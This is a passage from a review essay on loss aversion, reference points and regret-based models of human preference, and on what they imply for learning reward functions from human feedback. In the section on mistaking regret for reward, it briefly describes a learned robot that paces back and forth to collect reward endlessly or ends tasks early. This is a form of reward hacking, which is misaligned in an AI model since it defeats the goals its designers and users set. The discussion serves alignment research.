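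Inertia can mimic loss aversion in gambles too, since refusing a gamble usually means doing nothing. Suppose someone weighs gains and losses equally but won't act unless a gamble is worth at least $10 on average. They will want a possible win of $40 to risk losing $20, which looks like a λ of 2, but only $120 to risk losing $100, which looks like a λ of 1.2. The extra amount they want on top of the possible loss stays at $20. But for the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's study, it rose from $51 to $130 as the possible loss grew from $50 to $150. The students also showed loss aversion when they compared two gambles and couldn't choose to do nothing. A fixed reluctance to act therefore can't explain all of the results, although the sample was small.

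Researchers also dispute how loss aversion depends on the size of the stakes. Yechiam (2018) reviewed the early studies behind prospect theory and argued that researchers had read too much into them, and that loss aversion does not appear for small to moderate losses. As Undark reports, Ert and Erev found in six experiments that changing the stakes, or changing which option preserved the status quo, altered how people weighed losses.

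Mrkva, Johnson, Gächter and Herrmann (2020) replied to the critics with evidence of loss aversion in five samples, including for small amounts. They argued that its strength varies in ways that theory can predict. For example, people with more knowledge and experience of a subject were less loss averse about it, but still loss averse.

Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, then repeated the decision tasks from that reply. They got the same result with the original design, which offered gains and losses of different sizes, presented the losses in increasing order and let people keep the status quo. In five further studies with 2,001 participants, they instead used symmetric amounts in random order and found no loss aversion for small sums. FORRT's replication database lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Moderating Loss Aversion*.

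The exchange supports a narrower claim than either side made at first. People often act as if losses count for more than equal gains, especially when the stakes are high, but at low stakes the effect depends heavily on how the experimenter asks the question. This is a problem for applying a standard loss-aversion coefficient λ to feedback on machines, because a person comparing two chatbot answers usually has very little to lose, and the evidence for loss aversion is weakest when stakes are low.

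### Loss aversion without losses

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, proposed that many of these patterns come from the difficulty of the task. Participants valued lotteries that paid the contents of one box drawn at random from a hundred. They also valued "mirrors", which paid the average of all hundred boxes and so carried no risk. Anyone could calculate a mirror's exact value with arithmetic. People made similar errors with both, including apparent loss aversion for mirrors that could not lose them any money. Those who showed the patterns strongly in one task also tended to show them in the other.

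Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025) replied that many participants had misunderstood the mirrors. About three quarters had made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Participants who made no mistakes valued the mirrors close to their true worth but still showed the usual patterns with lotteries. If the reply is right, Oprea's results mostly show that people mistook one task for the other. But similar confusion is also likely among people who give feedback on long or technical answers, and a learner could then infer loss aversion from people who were only confused by the question.

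### Differences between people

Many people are far from the average of about 2, which makes it less useful. Chapman, Snowberg, Wang and Camerer (2024) measured attitudes to losses in representative samples of the US population and found that around half of the participants were loss tolerant, meaning they gave losses less weight than gains. Many accepted gambles that would lose them money on average. In laboratory samples of college-age people, only about a quarter were loss tolerant. Since about half of the studies in Brown and colleagues' collection used students, the usual finding that most people are loss averse may partly reflect who took part.

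Brown and colleagues found higher coefficients in studies of the general population than in studies of university students, which is the opposite of what Chapman and colleagues' results would suggest. But Brown and colleagues compared studies that differed in many other ways, so the evidence from Chapman and colleagues seems stronger on this point. Chapman and colleagues also found that a person's attitude to losses was about as stable over time as their attitude to risk, so the variation between people is not just noise.

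Correcting for average loss aversion makes the inference worse for a loss-tolerant person. Suppose the car's owner weights speed and safety equally but has a λ of 0.5. She will give up a unit of safety for only half a unit of speed. A car that ignores loss aversion will estimate that safety has half the weight of speed, and one that assumes a λ of 2 will estimate that it has a quarter of the weight.

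### What can a learner assume?

The same arithmetic gives a rough test for any fixed value. If we measure error as a ratio, assuming a λ of 2 is better than assuming no loss aversion (a λ of 1) only when the person's real λ is above √2, or about 1.41. The median of the published estimates, 1.69, is above that threshold. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's average of 1.31 is below it, as are the half of Americans whom Chapman and colleagues classed as loss tolerant. A single λ of 2 is therefore hard to defend as a default for individuals. It might be reasonable for predicting the average response to money gambles with fairly large stakes, which most of the evidence comes from.

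A distribution over people is easier to defend, provided it is wide and gives substantial weight to values at or below 1. The learner can then narrow it for each person as they answer. The learner should not base this distribution on the spread between published papers, because each paper's estimate averages out most of the differences between its participants.

But a distribution over people still treats λ as a fixed trait of each person, and Walasek and Stewart's experiments suggest that the same person could show loss aversion in one set of questions and none in another. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) found that 812 estimates of prospect theory's parameters, from 166 papers, varied systematically with the procedure used to elicit them. The most defensible assumption is that λ can vary with both the person and the task, even though this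 requires more data. A learner that can't collect enough data should at least check whether its conclusions about the person stay the same when λ changes from 1 to 2.

Most of this evidence concerns money. Of the 185 studies in Brown and colleagues' 150 papers, 154 used monetary rewards, real or hypothetical. They saw no clear difference between monetary and other rewards, but had few non-monetary studies to compare. Their search for papers ended in early 2018, well before rating chatbot answers became routine work. Someone who rates an answer or a robot's path doesn't win or lose money, and may not see either option as a loss. Until someone measures λ for judgements of machine output, a value of 1 remains a serious possibility.

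## What do people compare an outcome with when they judge it?

A learner needs a reference point to apply a loss aversion coefficient, because the reference point determines which outcomes count as losses. If an employee expected a 10% pay rise and gets 5%, the outcome is a gain of 5 percentage points relative to her old salary but a loss of 5 points relative to the rise she expected.

### Four candidates

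Collins's *Reference dependence* lists the main theories: people compare an outcome with the status quo, their recent consumption, a goal, or what they recently expected. Early work on prospect theory mostly assumed the status quo, which suits many laboratory experiments but fits ordinary trade badly. Someone who sells their own bike may experience the sale as a loss, but a bike shop owner presumably doesn't feel a loss at every sale.

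If people compare outcomes with their recent consumption, their reference point gradually adjusts when their consumption changes. A lottery winner feels rich in the week after the draw, but a year later they judge other things against their new standard of living.

A problem that Collins takes from Heath and colleagues (1999) shows how comparing an outcome with a goal could lead to a different judgment than comparing it with the status quo. Sally and Trish both usually do 25 sit-ups. One day Sally aims for 31 and Trish for 39, and both stop, exhausted, after 35. Both did 10 more than usual, but Sally beat her goal by 4 and Trish missed hers by 4. If they compare the outcome with their goals, Sally should be pleased and Trish disappointed.

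Expectations are harder to distinguish from the other reference points. As Collins points out, someone whose life is stable expects the status quo to continue, recent consumption shapes what people expect next, and goals and expectations influence each other. A theory based on expectations can therefore often make the same predictions as its rivals.

### Plans that confirm themselves

Kőszegi and Rabin made the expectations theory precise by requiring the expectations to be rational. A shopper's reference point can't be buying a pair of shoes if she would decide at the till not to buy them. They call a plan a personal equilibrium if a person who expects to follow it then wants to follow it.

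The shopper from the earlier example gets consumption utility of $100 from the shoes, with η = 1 and λ = 2.25. Suppose the price is $120. If she planned to buy, buying brings no surprise and is worth 100 − 120 = −20. Leaving would gain her $120 in money but lose her $100 in shoes, for a total of 120 − 225 = −105, so she buys. If she planned not to buy, leaving is worth 0, while buying is worth −20 + 100 − 270 = −190, so she leaves. Both plans are personal equilibria, as they are at any price between about $61.50 and $162.50.

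Expectations can also be uncertain. In that case, the model compares each outcome with everything the person thought might happen and weights the comparisons by their probabilities. Suppose the shop has her size with probability q, and she plans to buy whenever it does. She will carry out the plan at any price up to

(200 + 125q) / (3.25 − 1.25q)

If the shop has her size a quarter of the time, the limit is about $79. If it has her size half the time, the limit is $100, and if it always does, the limit is $162.50. The more she expects to own the shoes, the more she will pay to avoid going without them.

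Several consistent plans can exist at once, and Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that people choose the one that makes them best off. When the shoes are always in stock at a known price, this shopper would buy at any price up to $100, because those are the prices at which buying as planned leaves her better off than leaving as planned. Her purchases would reveal her consumption utility exactly, so a learner that ignored reference points would still infer it correctly. The learner would infer it incorrectly if she settled on a worse plan, or if the price or the stock surprised her.

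A recent proposal does without expectations. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, derives the reference point from the preferences themselves. It is the outcome that maximizes a utility function in which the loss side carries a penalty weight of 1/λ. The index λ isn't a separate trait either. For a loss-side outcome y and a gain-side outcome z, it is the ratio of the two marginal utilities:

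λ = v_ℓ′(y) / v_g′(z)

Suppose, for example, that marginal utility on both sides falls with the square root of the amount, ignoring the theory's conditions at the extremes. Then λ is 2 for outcomes of £4 and £16, and 5 for outcomes of £1 and £25. If the theory were right, a learner could calculate the reference point and λ from a person's utility function and the available options. But the dependence on range is an axiom of the theory, so the theory is not evidence for it. Charles-Cadogan presents the result as conditional on a restricted class of preferences and does not claim that it replaces Kőszegi and Rabin's model.

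### A lottery ticket in an envelope

*Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou, 2021) tested whether choices depend more on what a person already holds or on the other options offered. Each participant chose once between lotteries and then played the one they chose. Lottery A offered prizes of £2, £4 or £6 and was worth £4.50 on average. Lottery B had the same average but was riskier, with a higher top prize. Some participants also saw a decoy, a worse version of A.

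A decoy effect occurs when people choosing between A and B pick A more often after a third option is added that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B. The noisy-rational model rules this out, because in that model a third option can reduce the shares of A and B but can't raise either share or change the ratio between them.

| What participants had | Number | Chose A | Chose B | Chose the decoy |
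|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B on the menu | 74 | 66% | 34% | – |
| A, B and the decoy on the menu | 78 | 54% | 45% | 1% |
| The same three, after receiving a ticket for B | 59 | 37% | 61% | 2% |

The decoy did not increase A's share, which fell by a statistically insignificant amount. Receiving a ticket for B, in an envelope opened two minutes before the choice, had a larger effect. The researchers stress the rise in B's share from 34% to 61%, which is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the two groups being compared also saw different menus. The difference was smaller between the groups that saw the same menu, where A's share fell from 54% to 37%, narrowly missing the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059).

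Inertia doesn't seem to explain the result, since only one person with a ticket for B mentioned convenience as a reason for keeping it. Kőszegi and Rabin's model can explain it, because someone who already holds a risky ticket has an uncertain reference point. Take a person with η = 1 and λ = 2.25 who values money in proportion to its amount. If her reference point is a sure £5, an even chance of £10 or nothing is worth only £1.88 to her because of the possible loss, so she keeps the £5. If her reference point is the gamble, swapping it for a sure £5 exposes her to just as much gain and loss as keeping it, so she is indifferent.

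The experiment does not show whether the reference point was the ticket or the expectation of playing it, because everyone who received a ticket for B could also expect to play B. Holding the ticket may also have changed what people paid attention to. Among participants who gave a clear reason for their choice, 68% of those with a ticket cited the largest possible prize or a taste for risk, compared with 31% of those who had only A and B on the menu.

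### What might a rater compare an answer with?

Each theory could apply to people rating chatbot answers. If recent experience sets the reference point, raters may compare an answer with the previous one they read, so a mediocre answer looks better after a bad one. If expectations set it, raters may compare the answer with the quality they expect from the chatbot. If raters judge against a goal, that goal may be the best answer the chatbot could have given.

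Raters may also compare an answer with the other answer on the screen. If one answer is more accurate and the other is friendlier, a rater who takes the first one they read as the reference point would see the second as a gain on one quality and a loss on the other. Loss aversion would then favour whichever answer came first. A simple test would be to show the same pair to other raters in the opposite order, although other causes could produce the same bias. When raters rank three or more answers, a decoy that poorly imitates one answer might also make the original look better.

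The ideas about previous answers, rival answers and decoys are conjectures based on research on purchases and gambles. Some evidence for the other two ideas, about the best available behaviour and what raters expect of a machine, comes from people who compared short clips of driving.

### Judging behaviour by its regret

Most methods that learn from comparisons of behaviour assume that people add up the reward in each clip. This total is the partial return, R, and the noisy-rational model for two clips, with β set to 1, becomes

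P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people instead judge how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. Let V*(s) be the total reward that a perfect decision maker could still collect from situation s. In a task without chance events, the regret of a clip is

regret = V*(start) − (R + V*(end))

and the probability of preferring clip 1 is

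P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret₂ − regret₁)))

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes and starts five steps from its goal, so V*(start) is −5. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the goal. It collects −2 and still needs three steps, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another clip, it takes two steps away from the goal. It also collects −2 but needs seven more steps, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip 50% of the time. The regret model predicts that they will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

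When luck plays a part, regret in the model depends on the decision, not on how things turned out. The regret of an action a in situation s is then V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where Q* is the average total reward from taking the action and behaving perfectly afterwards. Say a lottery ticket costs $1 and has a one in a thousand chance of winning $100. Buying it has a regret of 90 cents whether or not it wins, while the partial return of a winning ticket is $99.

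The regret model also guarantees that a learner given unlimited comparisons that follow it can find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The partial-return model doesn't guarantee this. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policies unchanged when all runs last equally long, but can change them when a run can end early. If the robot earned 1 point per step instead of losing 1, its best policy would be to avoid the goal forever. But the difference in partial return between any two clips of equal length would stay the same, so people who followed the partial-return model would give the same answers in both cases. The partial-return model also lacks the guarantee if people's answers contain no random errors, or if each clip shows only one action.

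### Fifty people and a delivery van

To find out which model describes people better, the researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them a game in which a delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned $50 for reaching the destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost $1 or $2, depending on the road surface. Coins added a dollar and roadblocks subtracted one. Participants practiced driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who seemed to have misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

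The regret model predicted these preferences with an average error (cross-entropy) of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for random guessing. This means the regret model gave people's actual answers a probability of roughly 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for a coin flip, so neither model predicted individual answers well. In a more direct test, using pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that did more to improve the van's prospects, with correlations of at least 0.3.

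The regret model's better predictions also helped when data were scarce. It led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model with training sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, while both models always did with about 180 or more. The researchers had chosen some of the clips specifically to help the partial-return model, which led to worse-than-random driving without them.

The researchers taught the participants the rewards, so the study shows how people judge progress towards a goal that someone else gave them. The researchers designed the game so that bad play was easy to spot but the best play was hard to work out from most positions. This made the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that people can tell the best behaviour from the rest. But the game had no chance events, so the data can't show whether people would ignore luck.

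### Mistaking regret for reward

If people judge by regret, systems that assume they judge by partial return misinterpret their feedback. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a system learns. The formulas for partial return and regret have the same form, so the number the system fits to each action as its reward is actually an estimate of the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is the negative of the action's regret.

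The mistake does little harm when the estimates are perfect. The best action in every situation scores 0 and every other action scores below 0, so a machine that maximizes the total will still choose the best actions. It may even learn faster, because each score already takes the future into account. This may explain why the partial-return model works well in practice even though it describes people less accurately.

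Estimated advantages can all be wrong by the same amount, because adding a constant to every step's advantage fits comparisons of equally long clips just as well. In the robot example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. If both estimates are 1.5 too high, a step away followed by a step back scores −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, and the robot can collect reward forever by pacing back and forth. If such loops have a negative total instead, a machine will try to end the task even when it should keep going.

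Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on small grid tasks, with simulated preferences that followed the regret model. They compared a machine that used the learned numbers as reward with one that took the highest-scoring action each time. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the loops correctly predicted which would do better. Including clips that continue after the task has ended, with no further reward, moved the best scores closer to 0, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the partial-return model is safe.

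They also offer a new reading of how developers train chatbots. Developers commonly fit a score to each answer and then train the model to produce high-scoring answers, as if nothing later in the conversation mattered. The program is the same whether the score is a reward for one turn or an advantage. Ignoring later turns seems hard to justify if the score is a reward, but if it is an advantage, the rater has already considered where the conversation is likely to go, so choosing the highest-scoring answer is correct.

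### Is regret a form of loss aversion?

Both regret and loss aversion compare an outcome with a benchmark. But nothing can beat the best available behaviour, so every clip is either a loss or neutral. Suppose a rater uses this benchmark and also has a loss aversion coefficient λ. The value of a clip is then −λ × regret, and the noisy-rational formula becomes

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·λ·(regret₂ − regret₁)))

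Because there are no gains to weigh against the losses, only the product of β and λ appears, so a loss-averse rater would give the same answers as a more careful rater with no loss aversion.

Unlike a hidden expectation or habit, the benchmark follows from the reward function and the rules of the task, so a learner can calculate it for every reward function it considers. This is why the regret model can guarantee identification, even though a hidden reference point can leave the learner unable to tell two goals apart.

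You can't tell from many comparisons which benchmark people used. When two clips start in the same situation, V*(start) is the same for both and cancels, leaving only the reward collected and the prospects at the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models people as using just those two quantities, adding the reward they see to the reward they anticipate. If people anticipate the best possible future, this model and the regret model predict the same choices between clips with a shared start in a task without chance events. Two chatbot answers to the same question also share a start, so a rater's choice between them can show that the rater thinks ahead, but not that the rater compared either answer with a perfect one.

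*SP3O* (2026) places its model between partial return and regret, keeping an estimate of future value but dropping some of the regret model's assumptions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole runs instead of short clips, which makes it harder to tell which actions deserve the credit.

### What raters expect of the machine

The regret model assumes that raters imagine perfect behaviour after the clip ends. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) question this assumption with the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for a clumsy one. Dandekar and colleagues propose keeping the regret formula but calculating each action's advantage for the driver the rater has in mind.

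The study tested whether such beliefs matter by showing some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

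People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for the cautious drives than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with the highest confidence. Since all the groups judged the same kind of clips, the result suggests that judgements depend on more than what the clips show. The crash video might simply have made people think about danger, but it also led them to describe the car's skills less favourably.

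This is the closest test so far of the idea that raters judge against what they expect. But in Dandekar and colleagues' model, expectations affect what a rater thinks will happen next, not whether a disappointing drive counts as a loss. A rater who expects little of a car might mark down a risky manoeuvre because they expect the car to fail later, or might praise an ordinary drive because it beat their expectations. The experiment tested only for the first effect.

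### Regret in the training of language models

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to written reasoning. They argue that people judge an unfinished solution by where it seems to be heading and by what the writer could have done instead. Their method, RePO, defines the regret of a reasoning step o, after a question and earlier steps q, as

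regret = −α·(log(π*(o|q) / π_ref(o|q)) − D)

π* is the ideal model, π_ref is the model before training, and α sets how strongly training keeps the two close together. The logarithm measures how much more likely π* is to write the step than π_ref is. D measures how far the model that wrote the rest of the solution differs from the ideal one. RePO therefore counts a step as worse if the model that wrote it was likely to go wrong afterwards, whereas the original regret model assumes perfect behaviour from then on. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, uses only the logarithm.

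With a model of 1.7 billion parameters, RePO had a length-adjusted win rate of 36.6% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. KTO, a method based on prospect theory, had 34.7%, and DPO had 23.9%. With a model of 4 billion parameters, KTO scored higher than RePO on another benchmark, Arena-Hard (63.9% to 60.1%), and on several mathematics tests.

Kim and colleagues also cut the endings off correct solutions and added the shortened versions to the training data as examples of worse answers. This raised DPO's score on a set of school mathematics problems by 5.2 points for the smaller model but left RePO's almost unchanged. They conclude that RePO already favours complete solutions, as people do.

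None of these results shows that human raters judge by regret. Language models wrote the answers in the training pairs and judged the results on the general benchmarks. In the mathematics data, the preferred answer was the correct one. RePO could be a better way to train a model even if people judge answers in some other way.

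## Does modelling loss aversion help a learner infer what someone wants?

A learner can infer λ and the reference point from a person's answers along with the goal, instead of fixing them in advance. This is easy to do in small examples, where it can prevent serious mistakes. The experimental evidence is much weaker. Most of the main studies, published between 2017 and 2022, used simulated people. The largest one with real people tested whether a robot could predict their choices when it already knew the rewards.

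### Treating λ and the reference point as unknown

The learner starts with a list of possible goals, a list of possible values of λ and a list of possible reference points. It gives each one a prior probability, meaning its probability before any feedback arrives. For every combination, the noisy-rational formula gives the probability of the answers the person actually gave. To judge a goal, the learner adds up the results for all the combinations that include it:

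P(goal | answers) ∝ P(goal) · Σ P(λ) · P(r) · P(answers | goal, λ, r)

The learner averages out λ and the reference point r by summing over every pair of their values. The symbol ∝ means that the learner then rescales the results so that the probabilities of the goals add up to 1. In this form, the formula assumes that the goal, λ and r are independent before the learner sees any evidence.

The car owner from the earlier example is used to the safer style. Her car asks her 20 times whether she would give up 1 unit of safety for 1.5 units of speed, and she accepts 8 times. The car starts with even odds on two possible goals. Either she weights speed and safety equally, or she weights safety twice as much as speed. The table compares three versions of the car. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the car gives to the right goal, so lower is better. A car that learned nothing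 would stay at even odds and score 0.69.

| What the car assumes | Probability of equal weights | Log loss if weights are equal | Log loss if safety counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| λ = 2 | over 99.9% | under 0.01 | 8.10 |
| λ = 1 or 2, at even odds | 53% | 0.63 | 0.76 |

Fixing λ at the right value helps a great deal, but fixing it at the wrong value leaves the car worse off than if it had not asked. Averaging over both values is much safer, but the car then learns almost nothing from the 20 answers, because loss aversion and a stronger preference for safety would produce the same acceptance rate.

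The car can make progress in inferring what its owner wants once her reference point moves. Suppose she has now driven in the faster style for a month, and the car assigns an 80% probability to that style feeling normal to her. The car offers three times to go back to the slower style, and she refuses each time. The third version of the car now assigns a 92% probability to equal weights. Its estimate of the probability that her reference point has moved also rises, from 80% to 96%.

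If she accepts all three offers instead, the probability that safety counts double rises to 81%. It would have risen to 96% if the car's model had assumed that her reference point had moved, but the model also includes the possibility that she is loss averse and still thinks of the safer style as normal.

Every extra unknown makes the calculation longer. With 20 possible values each for the speed weight, the safety weight, λ and the reference point, there are 160,000 combinations. That is manageable for comparisons, where each combination needs only a short formula. Demonstrations need more computation, because the learner has to work out how a person with each combination would plan a whole course of action.

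### Fitting a prospect-theory curve to behaviour

*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) presents a faster way to fit a prospect-theory curve to sequences of actions. It models a person who learns the value of each action by trial and error and judges surprises with a prospect-theory value function. The function has a weight and an exponent for gains, and a separate weight and exponent for losses. If the exponents are equal, λ is the weight on losses divided by the weight on gains.

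A surprise is the difference between what an action brings, including the prospects it leads to, and the value the agent had assigned to the action beforehand. The agent's estimate of that value settles where pleasant and unpleasant surprises balance on this curve.

For example, suppose an action brings 10 or nothing with equal probability, the exponents are 1 and λ is 2. If the agent values the action at q, the good outcome is a gain of 10 − q and the bad one is a loss of q, which counts double. The two balance when 10 − q = 2q, so q is 3.33 instead of the average of 5. If the outcomes are 110 and 100, the agent values the action at 103.33. It counts 100 as a loss because it expected more, even though 100 is a good outcome. Although Ratliff and Mazumdar set the reference point to zero surprise, their agents in effect compare outcomes with their own expectations.

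The fitting procedure starts with a guess at the four parameters. It calculates how an agent with those parameters would value each action and converts the values into probabilities with the noisy-rational formula. It then adjusts the parameters to make the recorded actions more probable, and repeats these steps until the improvement is negligible. This kind of search can get stuck on a poor answer, so Ratliff and Mazumdar ran it from five random starting points and kept the best result.

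The method was tested on simulated agents that moved around a small grid with rewards and penalties. After 1,000 recorded runs, the fitted model's action probabilities differed from the agent's by less than 5 percentage points on average. The method also worked well on simulated ride-hailing passengers, who chose between waiting and riding as the fare changed. That simulation used real fares and travel times from Washington, D.C., but the passengers' choices were simulated.

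In another test, Ratliff and Mazumdar fitted the wrong type of curve to a loss-averse agent, which weighted losses twice as heavily as gains. One of the curves was a simple exponential with no kink at the reference point. Its average error was 5.4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a prospect-theory curve, but it still reproduced the agent's most likely path. A model can therefore predict what a loss-averse agent will mostly do without representing loss aversion.

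A learner can predict someone's behaviour well without having found their goal. Ratliff and Mazumdar gave their method the true reward function, so it only had to find the curve describing how the agent values gains and losses. If the reward is also unknown, a wrong reward can predict the behaviour just as well. For example, a car might infer that its owner prefers safety when the owner is actually loss averse.

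*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) simulated pairs of people who had to leave a room by different doors without colliding. The simulated people distorted probabilities as prospect theory describes, and thought only one or two steps ahead about what the other would do. The learner used 100 demonstrations to infer 25 reward values for each person, as well as the strength of the distortion and the depth of reasoning. Its reward estimates correlated with the true rewards at 0.88 on average, compared with 0.54 for a standard method that modelled neither the distortion nor the limited reasoning.

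This is some evidence that parts of prospect theory can help a learner recover a goal, but it isn't evidence about loss aversion. Tian and colleagues made every reward positive, as their convergence proofs required, and set the reference point at zero. Nothing counted as a loss, so the loss aversion parameter λ had no effect. The standard method also lacked a model of limited reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from modelling limited reasoning and how much from prospect theory. The demonstrations came from the same model that the learner used to interpret them, and real people would not follow that model so exactly.

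### Can biased behaviour reveal more?

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan tested whether a perfectly rational person is the easiest to learn from, using 20 randomly generated environments. Each environment had 10 states, or situations. Each state had two available actions, and each action led to one of two randomly chosen states. Leaving any of three particular states brought a reward. Each of these three rewards could take four values, so there were 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible goals.

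The researchers simulated people with different biases, and the learner observed each person for 3, 15 or 30 steps. The researchers gave the learner the exact form and strength of the bias, and it calculated the exact probability of every goal. Any remaining uncertainty therefore came from the behaviour, not from a flawed algorithm. With 64 equally likely goals, a learner with no observations would have a log loss of 4.16.

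The biases included random errors, short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting, optimism, an illusion of control over chance events, a habit of caring only about the best moment of an experience, and a "prospect bias" based on prospect theory. With 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except the prospect bias had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a rational person. Moderate optimism was the most informative. Other strengths, especially extreme ones, made the inference harder.

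A bias can help because rational behaviour is often the same under many goals. Suppose one action is worth θ and the other is worth nothing. A rational person takes the first action for any positive θ, so their choices don't show how large θ is. A noisily rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if θ is 2 and 95% if θ is 3. Chan, Critch and Dragan used a similar example to prove that noisy behaviour can identify the goal completely when rational behaviour reveals nothing. The proof assumes that the learner knows the exact probabilities of the person's choices, which would take many observations to estimate.

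A similar effect appeared in a simulated driving task with four possible goals, where a learner with no data would have a log loss of 1.39. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars, however much they cared about speed, so the learner's log loss stayed at 1.38. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, so watching them reduced the log loss to 0.69.

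### Why was the prospect bias different?

The simulated people with the prospect bias replaced each reward r with

f(r) = log(1 + r) for a gain, and f(r) = −c·log(1 + |r|) for a loss

and then planned perfectly. The number c plays the role of λ. But this formula combines loss aversion with a strongly curved value function, and the curve remains even when c is 1. Suppose a task costs 1 at each of ten steps and then pays 20. Ignoring discounting, the total is a gain of 10. A person with c = 1 experiences ten losses of 0.69 and one gain of 3.04, so they refuse the task although they have no loss aversion at all.

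The curve can also counteract loss aversion. The researchers repeated the experiment on a grid where falling into a hole meant a loss of 10 and the best reward was a gain of 4. For a rational person, the hole is 2.5 times as bad as that reward is good. With c = 1 it is only about 1.5 times as bad, and c has to reach about 1.7 before it is 2.5 times as bad again, so a person with a c of 1.5 would look slightly reckless.

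Another limitation is that the reference point is fixed at zero, so c matters only for negative rewards. The paper doesn't specify whether any of the 20 random environments had negative rewards, and if none did, c had no effect. Either way, the experiment didn't include the changes in reference point that gave the car useful information about its owner.

Loss aversion by itself can make behaviour either more or less informative, as a simple bet suggests. Suppose the bet offers an even chance of gaining 10 or suffering some harm, and the learner wants to know how bad the harm is for this person. If the harm is worth either −4 or −8, a rational person accepts the bet in both cases, so the learner finds out nothing. A person with a λ of 2 accepts if the harm is −4 and refuses if it is −8, so the learner can tell which value is right. If the harm is worth either −8 or −12, the learner can tell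 from the rational person's choice but not from the loss-averse person's, because the loss-averse person refuses in both cases.

Loss aversion thus moves the point where a person's behaviour changes, and whether this helps the learner depends on which goals it needs to tell apart. The exception might be due to the curve, the fixed reference point, loss aversion or the particular environments. Since the researchers did not vary these separately or explain the exception, their result shouldn't count as evidence that loss-averse people are hard to learn from.

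The exception also compares a biased person with a rational one, assuming the learner models both correctly. A designer faces a different question. The designer can't choose how rational people are, and needs to know what happens if the learner ignores a bias that people have.

### Is a rough model good enough?

Chan, Critch and Dragan tested this too, by letting the learner treat biased people as noisily rational with β = 10. The damage was much larger than any difference between the biases. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. In one example, a person walked to a nearby reward because they didn't look far enough ahead to see a better one farther away. The learner inferred that the distant reward couldn't be much better than the near one.

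The model of the bias didn't have to be exact, however. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A learner could do better even if it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, for instance that the person discounted the future heavily when they actually planned only a few steps ahead.

The car example suggests that rough values can help with loss aversion as well. Suppose the owner weights speed and safety equally but has a λ of 3. She will typically accept about 4 of the 20 offers to trade safety for speed. From those choices, a car that assumes no loss aversion gives equal weights a probability of only 0.2%, while a car that assumes a λ of 2 gives them 52%. The second car has hardly learned anything about her goal, but it isn't nearly certain of the wrong one. If the person isn't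 loss averse, though, assuming a λ of 2 can be just as damaging, as the table showed.

### Predicting drivers and tower builders

The simulated people in these experiments followed their assigned biases exactly. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) used real people to compare the noisy-rational model with one based on prospect theory. The prospect-theory model added the loss-aversion parameter λ, separate curves for gains and losses, and two parameters for how people distort probabilities.

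In the first study, 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. If they stopped, they would be late and pay a fine. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. Kwon and colleagues set the chance of a red light at 5% or 95%. They also varied how much participants knew about this chance and whether they had only eight seconds to decide.

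Most people stopped in every condition. At 95%, this was the better choice, and the two models predicted it equally well. At 5%, the ticket cost $25 on average, less than stopping did, yet most people still stopped. The noisy-rational model can't predict this at any β, but the prospect-theory model can, and its predictions were significantly more accurate.

The second study involved building a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stayed up, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. Most of the 50 online survey respondents preferred the stable tower, and only the prospect-theory model predicted this.

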